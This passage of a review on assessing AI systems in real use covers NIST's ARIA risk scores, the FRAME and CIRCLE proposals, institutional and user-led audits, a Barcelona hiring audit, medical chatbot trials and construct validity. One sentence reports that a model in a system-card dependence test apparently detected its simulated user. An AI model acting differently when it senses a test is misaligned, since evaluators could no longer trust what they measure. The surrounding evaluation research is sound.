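NIST examined the applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people deliberately tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it as they normally would and then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators labelled 508 of the resulting dialogues, and NIST combined their labels with the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) published these examples:

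| Level of testing | Application A (travel) | Application B (television) | Application C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each column covers a different application and task, so the columns cannot be compared. Within a column, the results depend heavily on the level of testing. The meal planner looked risky when tested with fixed prompts but much less risky with ordinary users, while the television application looked worst with ordinary users.

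The questionnaires help to explain the television result. The field testers' answers produced a risk score of 0 on whether the application had revealed spoilers, but a score of 5 on each of three other questions, about how helpful, complete and satisfying the information was. The application apparently avoided spoilers but was not very useful. Under NIST's rules, withholding permitted information counts as a violation, just like releasing prohibited information.

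These numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of the applications. The fixed test used three prompts for television and eight for meals, so a different list might have reversed the pattern. The levels also combine different measures, because a test with fixed prompts has no user to fill in a questionnaire. Human judgement added further uncertainty. Before calibration, annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they had to say whether an application had violated its rules.

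The proxies let NIST study risky behaviour without exposing anyone to it, but their construct validity is uncertain, because a chatbot that avoids revealing a television finale may not protect a medical record equally well. Each session pairs one tester with one application for one task, so the format is poorly suited to studying harms that build up over months, such as dependence on a chatbot. NIST is continuing with the approach, and its website lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations dated September 2026.

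### Two proposals for larger trials

Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters, who both worked on ARIA's evaluation plan, propose a larger effort in *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026). The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, would centre on a "testing sandbox" in which thousands of people, working remotely, use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks. Participants would report when they relied on the output, worked around it or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks in parallel, and researchers would score both sets of records by the same criteria.

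FRAME is designed to measure the gap between the two sets. A transport company, for example, might want to know which steps in routing and customer notification can run without staff. If the scripted sessions go smoothly but dispatchers keep overriding the system, the company has learned something that a benchmark would not have shown.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) is a companion framework for deciding what to measure. It sets out six stages and illustrates them with an imaginary school considering a chatbot.

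1. **Contextualize.** Teachers, school leaders and the community say what matters to them. Here, they worry that teachers and students will over-rely on the chatbot.
2. **Identify.** Evaluators define over-reliance in terms of things they can observe, such as teachers deferring to the chatbot's judgement, and design tests around them.
3. **Represent.** A varied group of people uses the system in a trial. Evaluators also recruit people who do not normally use AI, and give their answers extra weight so that enthusiasts do not dominate.
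4. **Compare.** Evaluators analyse the records, for instance by counting how often teachers check an AI-written quiz against what students are supposed to learn.
5. **Learn.** The school and other interested groups discuss what the findings mean for them.
6. **Extend.** The school goes on monitoring the chatbot after adopting it.

This procedure usefully ties every number to a concern that somebody in the school raised, but its first stage can capture only concerns that people already have. If no one thinks to mention that the chatbot handles some dialects badly, over-reliance will get all the attention. However, CIRCLE recommends that the later monitoring include an open-ended search for surprises.

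ARIA has produced scores, but FRAME and CIRCLE are so far only designs. The classroom example is an illustration rather than a trial, and it has produced no findings about over-reliance. The three projects share several contributors, so their agreement about what is wrong with current evaluation is not independent confirmation.

### Auditing an institution

Some assessments focus on whether an organisation is fit to use a system at all. In a 2022 audit, Evani Radiya-Dixit of the University of Cambridge examined three deployments of facial recognition by British police. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had each used cameras to scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist, and South Wales Police had also tried out a phone app that let officers identify people they had stopped.

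Radiya-Dixit drew up a scorecard of minimum ethical and legal standards for police in England and Wales. Its questions covered the law, the reliability of the technology, how officers use it to make decisions, and the expertise and accountability behind its use. All three deployments failed to meet the standards. Testing the software's accuracy would have addressed only part of the scorecard, and a force could fail the rest even if its software made no errors.

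An audit of this kind needs no experiment or access to the model, but it depends heavily on the institution's written records. A police force with good records may do better than an equally careful force with poor ones. The result also depends on which standards the auditor chooses, and a force might dispute that choice. A failed standard is a hazard because the institution lacks a protection it should have, but it does not establish how many people officers wrongly stopped.

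Missing records are a common obstacle to assessment. Computer Weekly's *Scrutinising AI requires holistic, end-to-end system audits* reports on a conference in Barcelona where auditors compared their experiences. Gemma Galdon-Clavell, who directs the auditing firm Eticas, said that developers do not document the reasons for their decisions, so an auditor sees only the finished model. According to Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, technology firms often do not know whether their training data contain personal information.

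A supplier's intellectual property rights can also prevent a public body from inspecting a system it has bought. Jat Singh of the University of Cambridge described how such rights stopped officials in New South Wales, Australia, from examining a decision by a privately supplied welfare system. The state government then added a clause to its tenders requiring the company to hand over the information. Buyers have the most bargaining power before they sign, so a deployer that wants an audit later has to plan for it when buying the system.

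The auditors in Barcelona wanted a common method but disagreed about how much of it to standardise. Michael Veale, an academic who studies digital rights, thought some procedural and technical aspects were suitable for standards, but warned against letting standards bodies make social and political choices. Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, feared that a fixed checklist would end the questioning that uncovers harm. Galdon-Clavell proposed adversarial auditing, in which outsiders reverse-engineer a system and so expose audits that were only box-ticking.

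### Impact assessments, interviews and observation

In an impact assessment, an organisation describes whom a system could affect and how, and what the organisation will do about those effects. The assessment is based on documents and consultation, and the law requires one for some systems. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) cite a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, in which consulting stakeholders starts with identifying the groups the system is most likely to harm. They also recommend that evaluators and stakeholders begin by agreeing on the problems to tackle and the improvements they want, and estimate what might happen without the evaluation.

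An organisation can do all this before anyone uses the system, so impact assessment can be the earliest of the methods here. But it only produces predictions. Assessors may overlook a harm that none of them has experienced, or play down one that would delay a launch. Metcalf sees its value partly in the habits it creates, since it forces an organisation to find out how its system was built and what it does in the world. He adds that an assessment should give the people affected a basis for demanding changes, which it cannot do if the organisation keeps it to itself.

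Interviews can test some of the predictions. Brown said that most of the risk his firm finds, even beyond problems like bias, lies where an algorithm interacts with a person. His remedy is to ask that person what they think the algorithm's output means and how they use it. For example, an interview might show that a judge reads a "high risk" court score as a warning about violence when it only estimates the chance of a missed court date, a misunderstanding that testing the score alone would not reveal.

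But people do not always report their own behaviour accurately, as the false memories in the advertising study suggest. A judge may sincerely claim to ignore a score that sways the decision. Researchers therefore also watch people at work, or follow a group through a whole process, such as applicants through a hiring round. Schwartz and Waters describe a workplace field study in which observers found that generative AI created extra work, although test scores alone might have led managers to expect it to save staff time. Employees juggled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of duties, and had more intense and fragmented working days.

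This kind of observation is good at uncovering effects that nobody thought to ask about in a survey, and at explaining how they arise. It is weaker at proving what caused them. A company that introduces AI may be cutting staff or seeking new business at the same time, and without a similar workplace that did not adopt the tool, an observer cannot easily tell which change caused an effect. People may also behave differently when a researcher is watching.

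### Audits led by users

All of these methods leave experts in charge. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) trace algorithm audits back to early audit studies, which were social science experiments on discrimination in housing and employment. Researchers in those studies often worked more closely with the communities concerned. Some scholars argue that these studies drifted away from their original goals over time.

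Several projects have made users part of the assessment again. People use Mozilla's RegretsReporter to report YouTube content they consider harmful, which gives researchers real cases but no way to change what YouTube shows. WeAudit goes further by letting users investigate an AI system together and report problems to its developers in a form they can act on. Such work has found image generators that stereotype non-Western cultures or leave out disabled people. According to *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026), users noticed such harms where researchers had missed them.

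Cha argues that chatbots which adapt to each user make this involvement more necessary. An older recommendation system picks from a fixed set of items, so an auditor can repeat an input and list the possible results. A personalised chatbot may answer the same question differently depending on months of earlier conversation, and there is no single pattern of behaviour to audit. In Cha's view, most current audits rest on three assumptions that fail here:

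- Auditors can specify harms without observing real interaction, for example by sending prompts to a model that remembers nothing about the user.
- Members of a demographic group experience harm in the same way. In fact, two people of the same ethnicity may read the same reply differently, and income or gender may alter the reading again.
- Harm stays the same over time. A user might at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of dishes from their culture, and later come to see them as stereotyping.

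Cha argues that having the chatbot learn what each user finds harmful would put the heaviest load on people from minority groups, who would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves to do so. Even in existing user-led audits, the people who do the work may not benefit from it, because their reports go towards a later version of the product. Cha proposes building ways for people to describe and contest harm during the conversation.

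This is a position paper and isn't based on a trial, but the first of these criticisms applies to the dependence test in Anthropic's system card, where the user was simulated and the model seemed to detect this. An audit of real long-term conversations would avoid both problems but would intrude considerably on users' privacy.

User-led audits can miss harms that users don't notice. Cha deliberately limits the argument to harms that people can identify and report. A woman who never saw an ad for a well-paid job had nothing to report, and the pattern was found only by using fake accounts. Someone who is growing dependent on a chatbot may enjoy using it and see no harm to report. Volunteers are also not a random sample, so the number of complaints doesn't show how common a problem is. User reports are most useful for helping auditors decide what to look for, guidance that white-box methods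 lacked when nobody had named the behaviour in advance.

### Comparing the methods

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Method | Cost | Time | Repeatability | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment on users | High | Weeks or longer | Good while the platform stays the same | Strong with random assignment and a control group |
| Field test with set tasks | High to set up, lower for each further system | Short sessions after long preparation | Good | Moderate; depends on having a comparison |
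| Audit of an institution | Moderate, mostly expert time | Weeks to months | Fair; the criteria are reusable but records vary | Weak |
| Impact assessment | Low to moderate | Weeks, before use begins | Fair; depends on who takes part | None; it predicts effects |
| Interviews and observation | High for each site | Weeks to months | Low | Weak, but good for suggesting explanations |
| User-led audit | Low for the auditor, higher for users | Open-ended | Low | Weak |

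At the rates Lam and colleagues paid, participants in the advertising study received about $11,000 in total. That is modest for a technology company, but it covered only 244 people for two weeks and excludes the work of building and running the software. Sending another thousand prompts to a chatbot usually costs far less, which probably helps explain why technical tests are popular.

An experiment can be hard to repeat even with funding. While Lam and colleagues were writing up their results, Google announced changes to Chrome that would limit what extensions like theirs could do. *The DSA's Blind Spot* lists low reproducibility and short-lived results among the weaknesses of current algorithm audits in general. Platforms change constantly, so a finding about last year's version may no longer hold.

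### Do results from one setting transfer?

Results may also fail to carry over from one setting to another. A tool that works well in a hospital with experienced nurses may cause chaos elsewhere. Selbst and colleagues' portability trap applies to findings about a tool as much as to the tool itself. If every deployment needs its own study, assessment in use becomes too expensive for most deployers, and regulators are left with local accounts that are hard to generalize.

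Schwartz and Waters reply that model-centred tests have the same problem, since lessons from one test set often fail to hold for other users and contexts. This is fair, but it shows only that neither approach is better on this point. More constructively, they propose running the same tasks with varied groups in many settings. CIRCLE similarly calls for organisations to share definitions and measures so that they can compare sites.

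That would help, but the more uniform the tasks become, the more they lose the local detail that justified testing outside the laboratory. ARIA's television task, for example, is easy to repeat anywhere because it has so little to do with any particular workplace. It will take trial results to show whether FRAME can have both scale and context.

The objection also matters more for some decisions than for others. A hospital deciding whether to keep a diagnostic tool needs evidence from its own wards, which a careful local study provides even if the findings apply nowhere else. A regulator deciding whether to allow the tool in every hospital needs much more evidence. One good study mainly helps the regulator identify what later studies should check, such as whether nurses elsewhere have the time to make the tool work.

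## How much can a good technical result hide?

Local studies can also contradict a reassuring figure that an organisation already has. Two studies published in 2026, one of a hiring service in Barcelona and one of medical chatbots in Britain, contain enough detail to work out how much such a figure left out.

### A hiring service with equal outcomes

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers from among registered job seekers. Its analysts search for them on TalentClue, a recruitment platform from an outside supplier. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 entries in the agency's records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so one person can account for many entries. The process has seven stages:

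1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to a single analyst.
3. The analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and search words. Nobody records which ones.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, whose supplier keeps the matching and ranking method secret.
5. TalentClue returns a set of profiles. Nobody records whom it left out.
6. The analyst reviews the profiles and draws up a shortlist, without written criteria or reasons.
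7. The employer interviews and hires. The agency does not systematically collect the results.

TalentClue's method could be anything from exact word matching to a learned measure of similarity, so the case is evidence about a partly automated system that may or may not contain a trained model.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. If we treat everyone else as a man, these shares give a disparate impact ratio for hiring of

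$$\frac{49.8 / 51.5}{50.2 / 48.5} \approx 0.93$$

which is well above the warning level of 0.80. The shortlisting rates look worse once the auditor separates the kinds of job:

| Type of role | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
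| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.830 |

For full-time roles the ratio is 9.00 / 11.87 = 0.758, and for mid-salary roles it is 7.43 / 9.45 = 0.786. Both are below 0.80, while women applying for part-time or low-paid work were at no disadvantage.

Averaging can hide this gap. Men's rate is about 11.8% for both full-time and part-time jobs. If half of the women's entries were for part-time jobs, women's overall rate would be 10.56% and the ratio just under 0.90, so the service would pass overall while failing on full-time jobs.

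Splitting the results by age and sector showed further gaps. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. From the youngest age group to the oldest, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's was 0.94, 0.87, 0.93 and 0.77, so only the oldest group clearly stands out, although Galdón-Clavell describes the gap as widening with age. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies and 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share rose in healthcare and did not change significantly in fifteen of the twenty sectors. The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average.

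For non-binary candidates, the ratio was 0.295. Analysts shortlisted about 10 of the 285 entries. At the rate for men, they would have shortlisted about 34. Galdón-Clavell treats this result as indicative because the group is so small.

### What the Barcelona figures can support

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to the model's output, the kind New York City's audit law requires, would have found this system fair. But the share of women among those hired depends on decisions that analysts and employers make after TalentClue returns its profiles, so it is not the platform's output. An audit of the platform alone would have compared the profiles it returned with those it left out, but the agency lacked the records to do this. The actual audit compares a coarse measure of the whole process with finer measures of the same process.

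Anyone with the agency's spreadsheet could have calculated most of those finer measures. A problem was visible even without splitting the data by job type, because the overall shortlisting rates for men and women differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017. That warning sign was in the first year's records, nine years before the audit appeared. The hiring figure that looked fair came from the last stage, where the agency's data are weakest. So part of the lesson is about how to aggregate the data and which stage to measure, and a purely technical auditor could have learned that too.

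By 2022 the gap had shrunk to less than 1.3 points. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, possibly because more people were competing for each vacancy. If the rate had halved for both men and women, the gap would also have halved, to about 3.3 points. It shrank further than that, so women's relative position improved, but the reason is not clear from the data. An auditor who looked only at 2022 would have reported a small gap and missed the larger one that came before.

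The absence of older people is a different kind of finding, because comparing groups within the records cannot reveal a group that is missing from them. Galdón-Clavell compared the candidates with Spain's labour force survey and found that people aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's active workforce but were effectively absent from the records. They may never have registered, employers and analysts may have excluded them, or someone may have cut off the ages when preparing the dataset. The last explanation is quite plausible because the group is missing entirely rather than underrepresented. The finding is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, though still a strong reason to investigate.

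The audit cannot establish what caused the other gaps either. Galdón-Clavell writes that they arise from how the components interact, but concedes that the data cannot separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the pool of applicants. The records don't include qualifications, skills or work experience. Analysts choose which vacancies to match people to, so candidates' own preferences are a less likely explanation for the gap in full-time roles, but differences in experience could still explain some of it.

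Some of the counts are also hard to reconcile. Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, but also counts more than 240,000 entries each for women and men, which together would make up nearly the whole dataset. The statistical tests treat entries as independent even though one person may account for many, so they probably make the results look more certain than they are.

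The study used the method of Galdón-Clavell's own firm, Eticas, and recommends continuous monitoring with support from independent evaluators, a service that a firm like Eticas could sell. This possible commercial interest is a reason for another team to repeat the analysis, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic in the table.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

A randomised trial can do more to locate a failure, because the researchers decide who gets which tool and record what happens. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about symptoms at home.

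Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, ranging from a cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a dangerous bleed around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five actions was best, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

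The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or trusted websites such as that of the National Health Service. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group supplied 600 responses, and the researchers scored the conditions in a response as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

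When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, about 60 percentage points lower. The control group did better, at about 47% according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, and the difference was statistically significant.

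The gap was smaller for the course of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for the people using them, and Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than its users. No group of users differed significantly from the control group. On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. That fits the results for naming conditions, but the trial found no such advantage in deciding where to seek care.

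### Where the exchange broke down

Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to trace the loss through each conversation. With real users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, or about 69% on average. Roughly 26 of the 60 points were therefore lost because the model didn't mention a relevant condition. The other 34 or so were lost because participants left a relevant condition out of their answer after the model had mentioned it.

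Incomplete descriptions explain part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message contained only some of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could reply.

The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions, because they had little ability to tell good ones from bad. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better.

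*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests a possible reason why people don't always use a chatbot's correct suggestion. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all the models favourably. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters, this is only tentative evidence.

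The models also made mistakes of their own. Two users described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Testers could have looked for this inconsistency without any participants by rewording the same message many times.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored at least 60%, the passing mark for humans. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

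The second check replaced the participants with simulated patients. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and consult one of the models, and ran 300 of these conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far below the 94.9% that the models achieved alone. The simulation therefore reproduced part of the loss that occurs in conversation, but missed nearly half of it. It also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard, because simulated and real users' scores on naming conditions were unrelated.

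Simulated patients were also too uniform. When choosing a course of action, they were right either all ten times or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar difference outside medicine when it compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong.

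*VeriSim* (2026) gave simulated patients realistic communication problems, and the diagnostic accuracy of seven models fell by between 15 and 25 percentage points. The larger models lost about 16 points and the smaller ones more than 20. This is a useful, inexpensive way to test how models cope with a patient's poor description. But it measures only the model's diagnosis, so it cannot capture the second loss, which happens after the model has replied.

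### Do newer studies narrow the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are far behind those available in late 2026. The participants were also imagining an illness, and were paid £2.25 to do so. People with real symptoms know more about how they feel and have more reason to be careful, though they may also be frightened.

The largest later study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), used real symptoms. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four were designed to get more information from the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used standard questions from medical history-taking, and two used questions the chatbot chose.

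The researchers counted a list as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a health professional. The versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Those that asked standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the first loss is largely due to the chatbot's design, and that a chatbot can reduce it by asking questions.

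These figures are not directly comparable with the 34.5% in the Oxford trial, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and did not test what users concluded from it. The closest equivalent in the Oxford trial is the 69% of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, and the improvement on that is modest. In the later study, only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis, and most of the researchers worked at Google, whose Gemini 2.0 Flash model ran the chatbot.

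*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. Benchmarks that begin with a tidy written case don't test whether a model can ask the questions needed to get that history. The paper uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between the patient's first words and the tidy case.

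Users notice the difficulty themselves. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) reports interviews with 15 people who had used ordinary chatbots for health questions. Some did not know whether they had described their symptoms fully enough and wanted the chatbot to tell them, but it didn't. Others asked the chatbot to interview them, got an overwhelming list of questions, and then asked for one at a time. In another Google study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people preferred an assistant that asked clarifying questions to one that mostly didn't, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions.

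Trials with trained users suggest that both losses depend on who is using the model and how. According to the review of trials in *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses in a 2024 trial, although the model did well alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians improved with AI assistance, but physicians and AI together still did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

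Medical students gained far more in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants. Students with a language model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. They had to enter the complete case using a set prompt, so incomplete descriptions were not a problem, and their training probably helped them judge the reply. Someone asking about a headache at home has neither a complete written case to enter nor medical training.

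None of these studies measures whether members of the public make better decisions with a current model. A trial of 6,360 laypeople in China comes closer, comparing DeepSeek's models with a search engine. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* lists the trial's questions, which include how people working with a model compare with the model alone. The trial has no published results so far. There is good reason to think that newer chatbots can get better information out of their users, but much less evidence on whether users make better use of the answers.

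### Errors between the parts

In both cases, the people with the reassuring figure had no measurement of what happened when one part of the system passed something to the next. In the medical trial, the largest loss came after a relevant suggestion appeared on the screen and before the participant answered. A test of the model ends before that point, and a test of the participant's medical knowledge would also miss the loss, because the chatbot was meant to make up for what the participant didn't know.

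This only partly resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where the legs and the software each worked as specified. The models in the trial were themselves wrong about the course of action in almost half of cases, even when they had the full scenario. Improving the model would therefore help, though the exam results suggest that more medical knowledge alone would not help much.

The Barcelona case may fit the same description, but the evidence is weaker. In real estate and architecture, women made up a smaller share of the shortlist than of the matched candidates, which points to the step where analysts review the platform's results. Analysts may have favoured men, or TalentClue may have ranked men higher and busy analysts stopped reading before the end of the list. The men may also have had more relevant experience. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the audit's evidence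 was not enough to tell which was right.

Bean and colleagues could do better because they had saved the conversations. Barcelona Activa had about half a million entries, but these did not include the search words, the order in which profiles appeared or the reasons for any rejection.

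## Why are social harms hard to turn into measurements?

With better records, the auditor in Barcelona could have found where women dropped out of the hiring process. But whether shortlisting women at 0.758 times the rate of men is unfair would still depend on what fairness means and how large a gap it allows. Social scientists call fairness, dependence and dignity "constructs", meaning things that nobody can observe directly. An assessor has to infer them from something observable, and the inference can go wrong at several points.

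### From a concept to a threshold

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from political science that separates a broad concept from its explicit definition, the instrument that measures it and the resulting numbers. Their main example is text that demeans social groups, which can threaten people's dignity. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, add a criterion, meaning a threshold beyond which a measurement signals a hazard. Together these give five steps:

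| Step | For demeaning text | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Define the concept | Choose which groups to cover and what counts as demeaning | Members of a group reject the definition |
| Choose observable signs | Comparisons of a group with animals, objects or diseases | The list omits slurs, or calling disabled people "inspirational" |
| Build an instrument | Annotators, written instructions and a scoring rule | Annotators miss patterns, or a software bug drops one sign from the total |
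| Collect measurements | Count the signs in a sample of a chatbot's replies | The sample does not resemble real conversations |
| Set a threshold | Decide how many cases are too many | Nobody can justify the number |

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from a concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, give only a general definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

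Who counts as dependent on a chatbot varies with how dependence is defined. A definition based on hours of use would include a translator who works with a chatbot all day but miss someone who talks to one for twenty minutes each evening instead of phoning a friend. A definition based on distress when the service is unavailable would include a different set of people, perhaps still including the translator if they were on a deadline. Either measure is easy to compute once chosen, but a company and a psychiatrist might well choose different ones.

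The threshold often gets the least attention. Rismani and colleagues reviewed nearly 800 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems and found little guidance on which results should prompt a change in design or use. Even an established threshold can seem arbitrary in practice. In Barcelona, the ratio for the best-paid jobs was just above the warning level of 0.80, but women seeking those jobs were still less likely than men to reach the shortlist.

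### Forms of construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings together tests that psychologists, education researchers and political scientists use to check their measures. One is reliability, which means getting similar results from similar inputs. One model rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It gave an experienced New York City teacher 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

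A reliable measure can still be consistently wrong, so Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish seven aspects of construct validity:

- Face validity is whether the results look plausible.
- Content validity is whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. A count of arrests is a poor measure of crime because it includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that led to no arrest.
- Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept that researchers have already validated.
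- Discriminant validity is whether the measure avoids picking up some other concept. It should correlate with measures of other things only as far as those things are themselves related.
- Predictive validity is whether the measure predicts related facts that did not go into it, as height roughly predicts weight.
- Hypothesis validity is whether the measure supports substantive hypotheses about the concept, such as that people of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health.
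- Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. Scoring teachers on test results, for example, encouraged them to teach to the test.

These checks can mislead when an assessor uses only one. Two risk scores that both use arrests to measure crime will probably agree with each other, and someone checking only convergent validity would take that agreement as evidence that the scores are valid. Consequential validity differs from the other checks because an accurate measurement can still do harm. Jacobs and Wallach include it because measures change the world they describe, as the teachers' scores did.

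### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so they use algorithms to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using risk scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

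At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. A simulation of a fairer ranking replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

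The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem came from its label, the outcome it was trained to predict. The developer used each patient's medical costs in the following year as a stand-in for medical need, but care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and to problems of trust and bias between patients and doctors. Because of the gap, an algorithm that predicts costs correctly will underestimate the needs of Black patients.

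This algorithm would have passed an accuracy test, because such a test compares predictions with the label, which here was cost. Patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs whatever their race. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. A fairness test that compared scores with costs for each race would also have shown almost nothing wrong. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

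To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data and looked at the patients each placed in the top 3%.

| Trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
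| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three algorithms predict costs and illness fairly similarly, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. Someone choosing between them on predictive performance alone would have had little warning of this difference.

There were good reasons to use cost as the label. The programme was partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might have benefited most from it. If saving money were the only goal, the case against the algorithm would be much weaker. The algorithm's validity therefore depends on what the health system is trying to achieve, which an auditor cannot determine by examining the model.

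Obermeyer and colleagues measured health by counting known conditions, which is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the count could understate the need among Black patients too. The researchers therefore checked blood pressure and laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same score.

The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced one measure of the bias by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a later method for comparing possible labels. In a test on these data, the method could identify the least biased label from only 1,024 patient records. But before anyone can use it, someone must suspect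 that a label is biased and have a better one to compare it with.

### Conflicting definitions of a fair risk score

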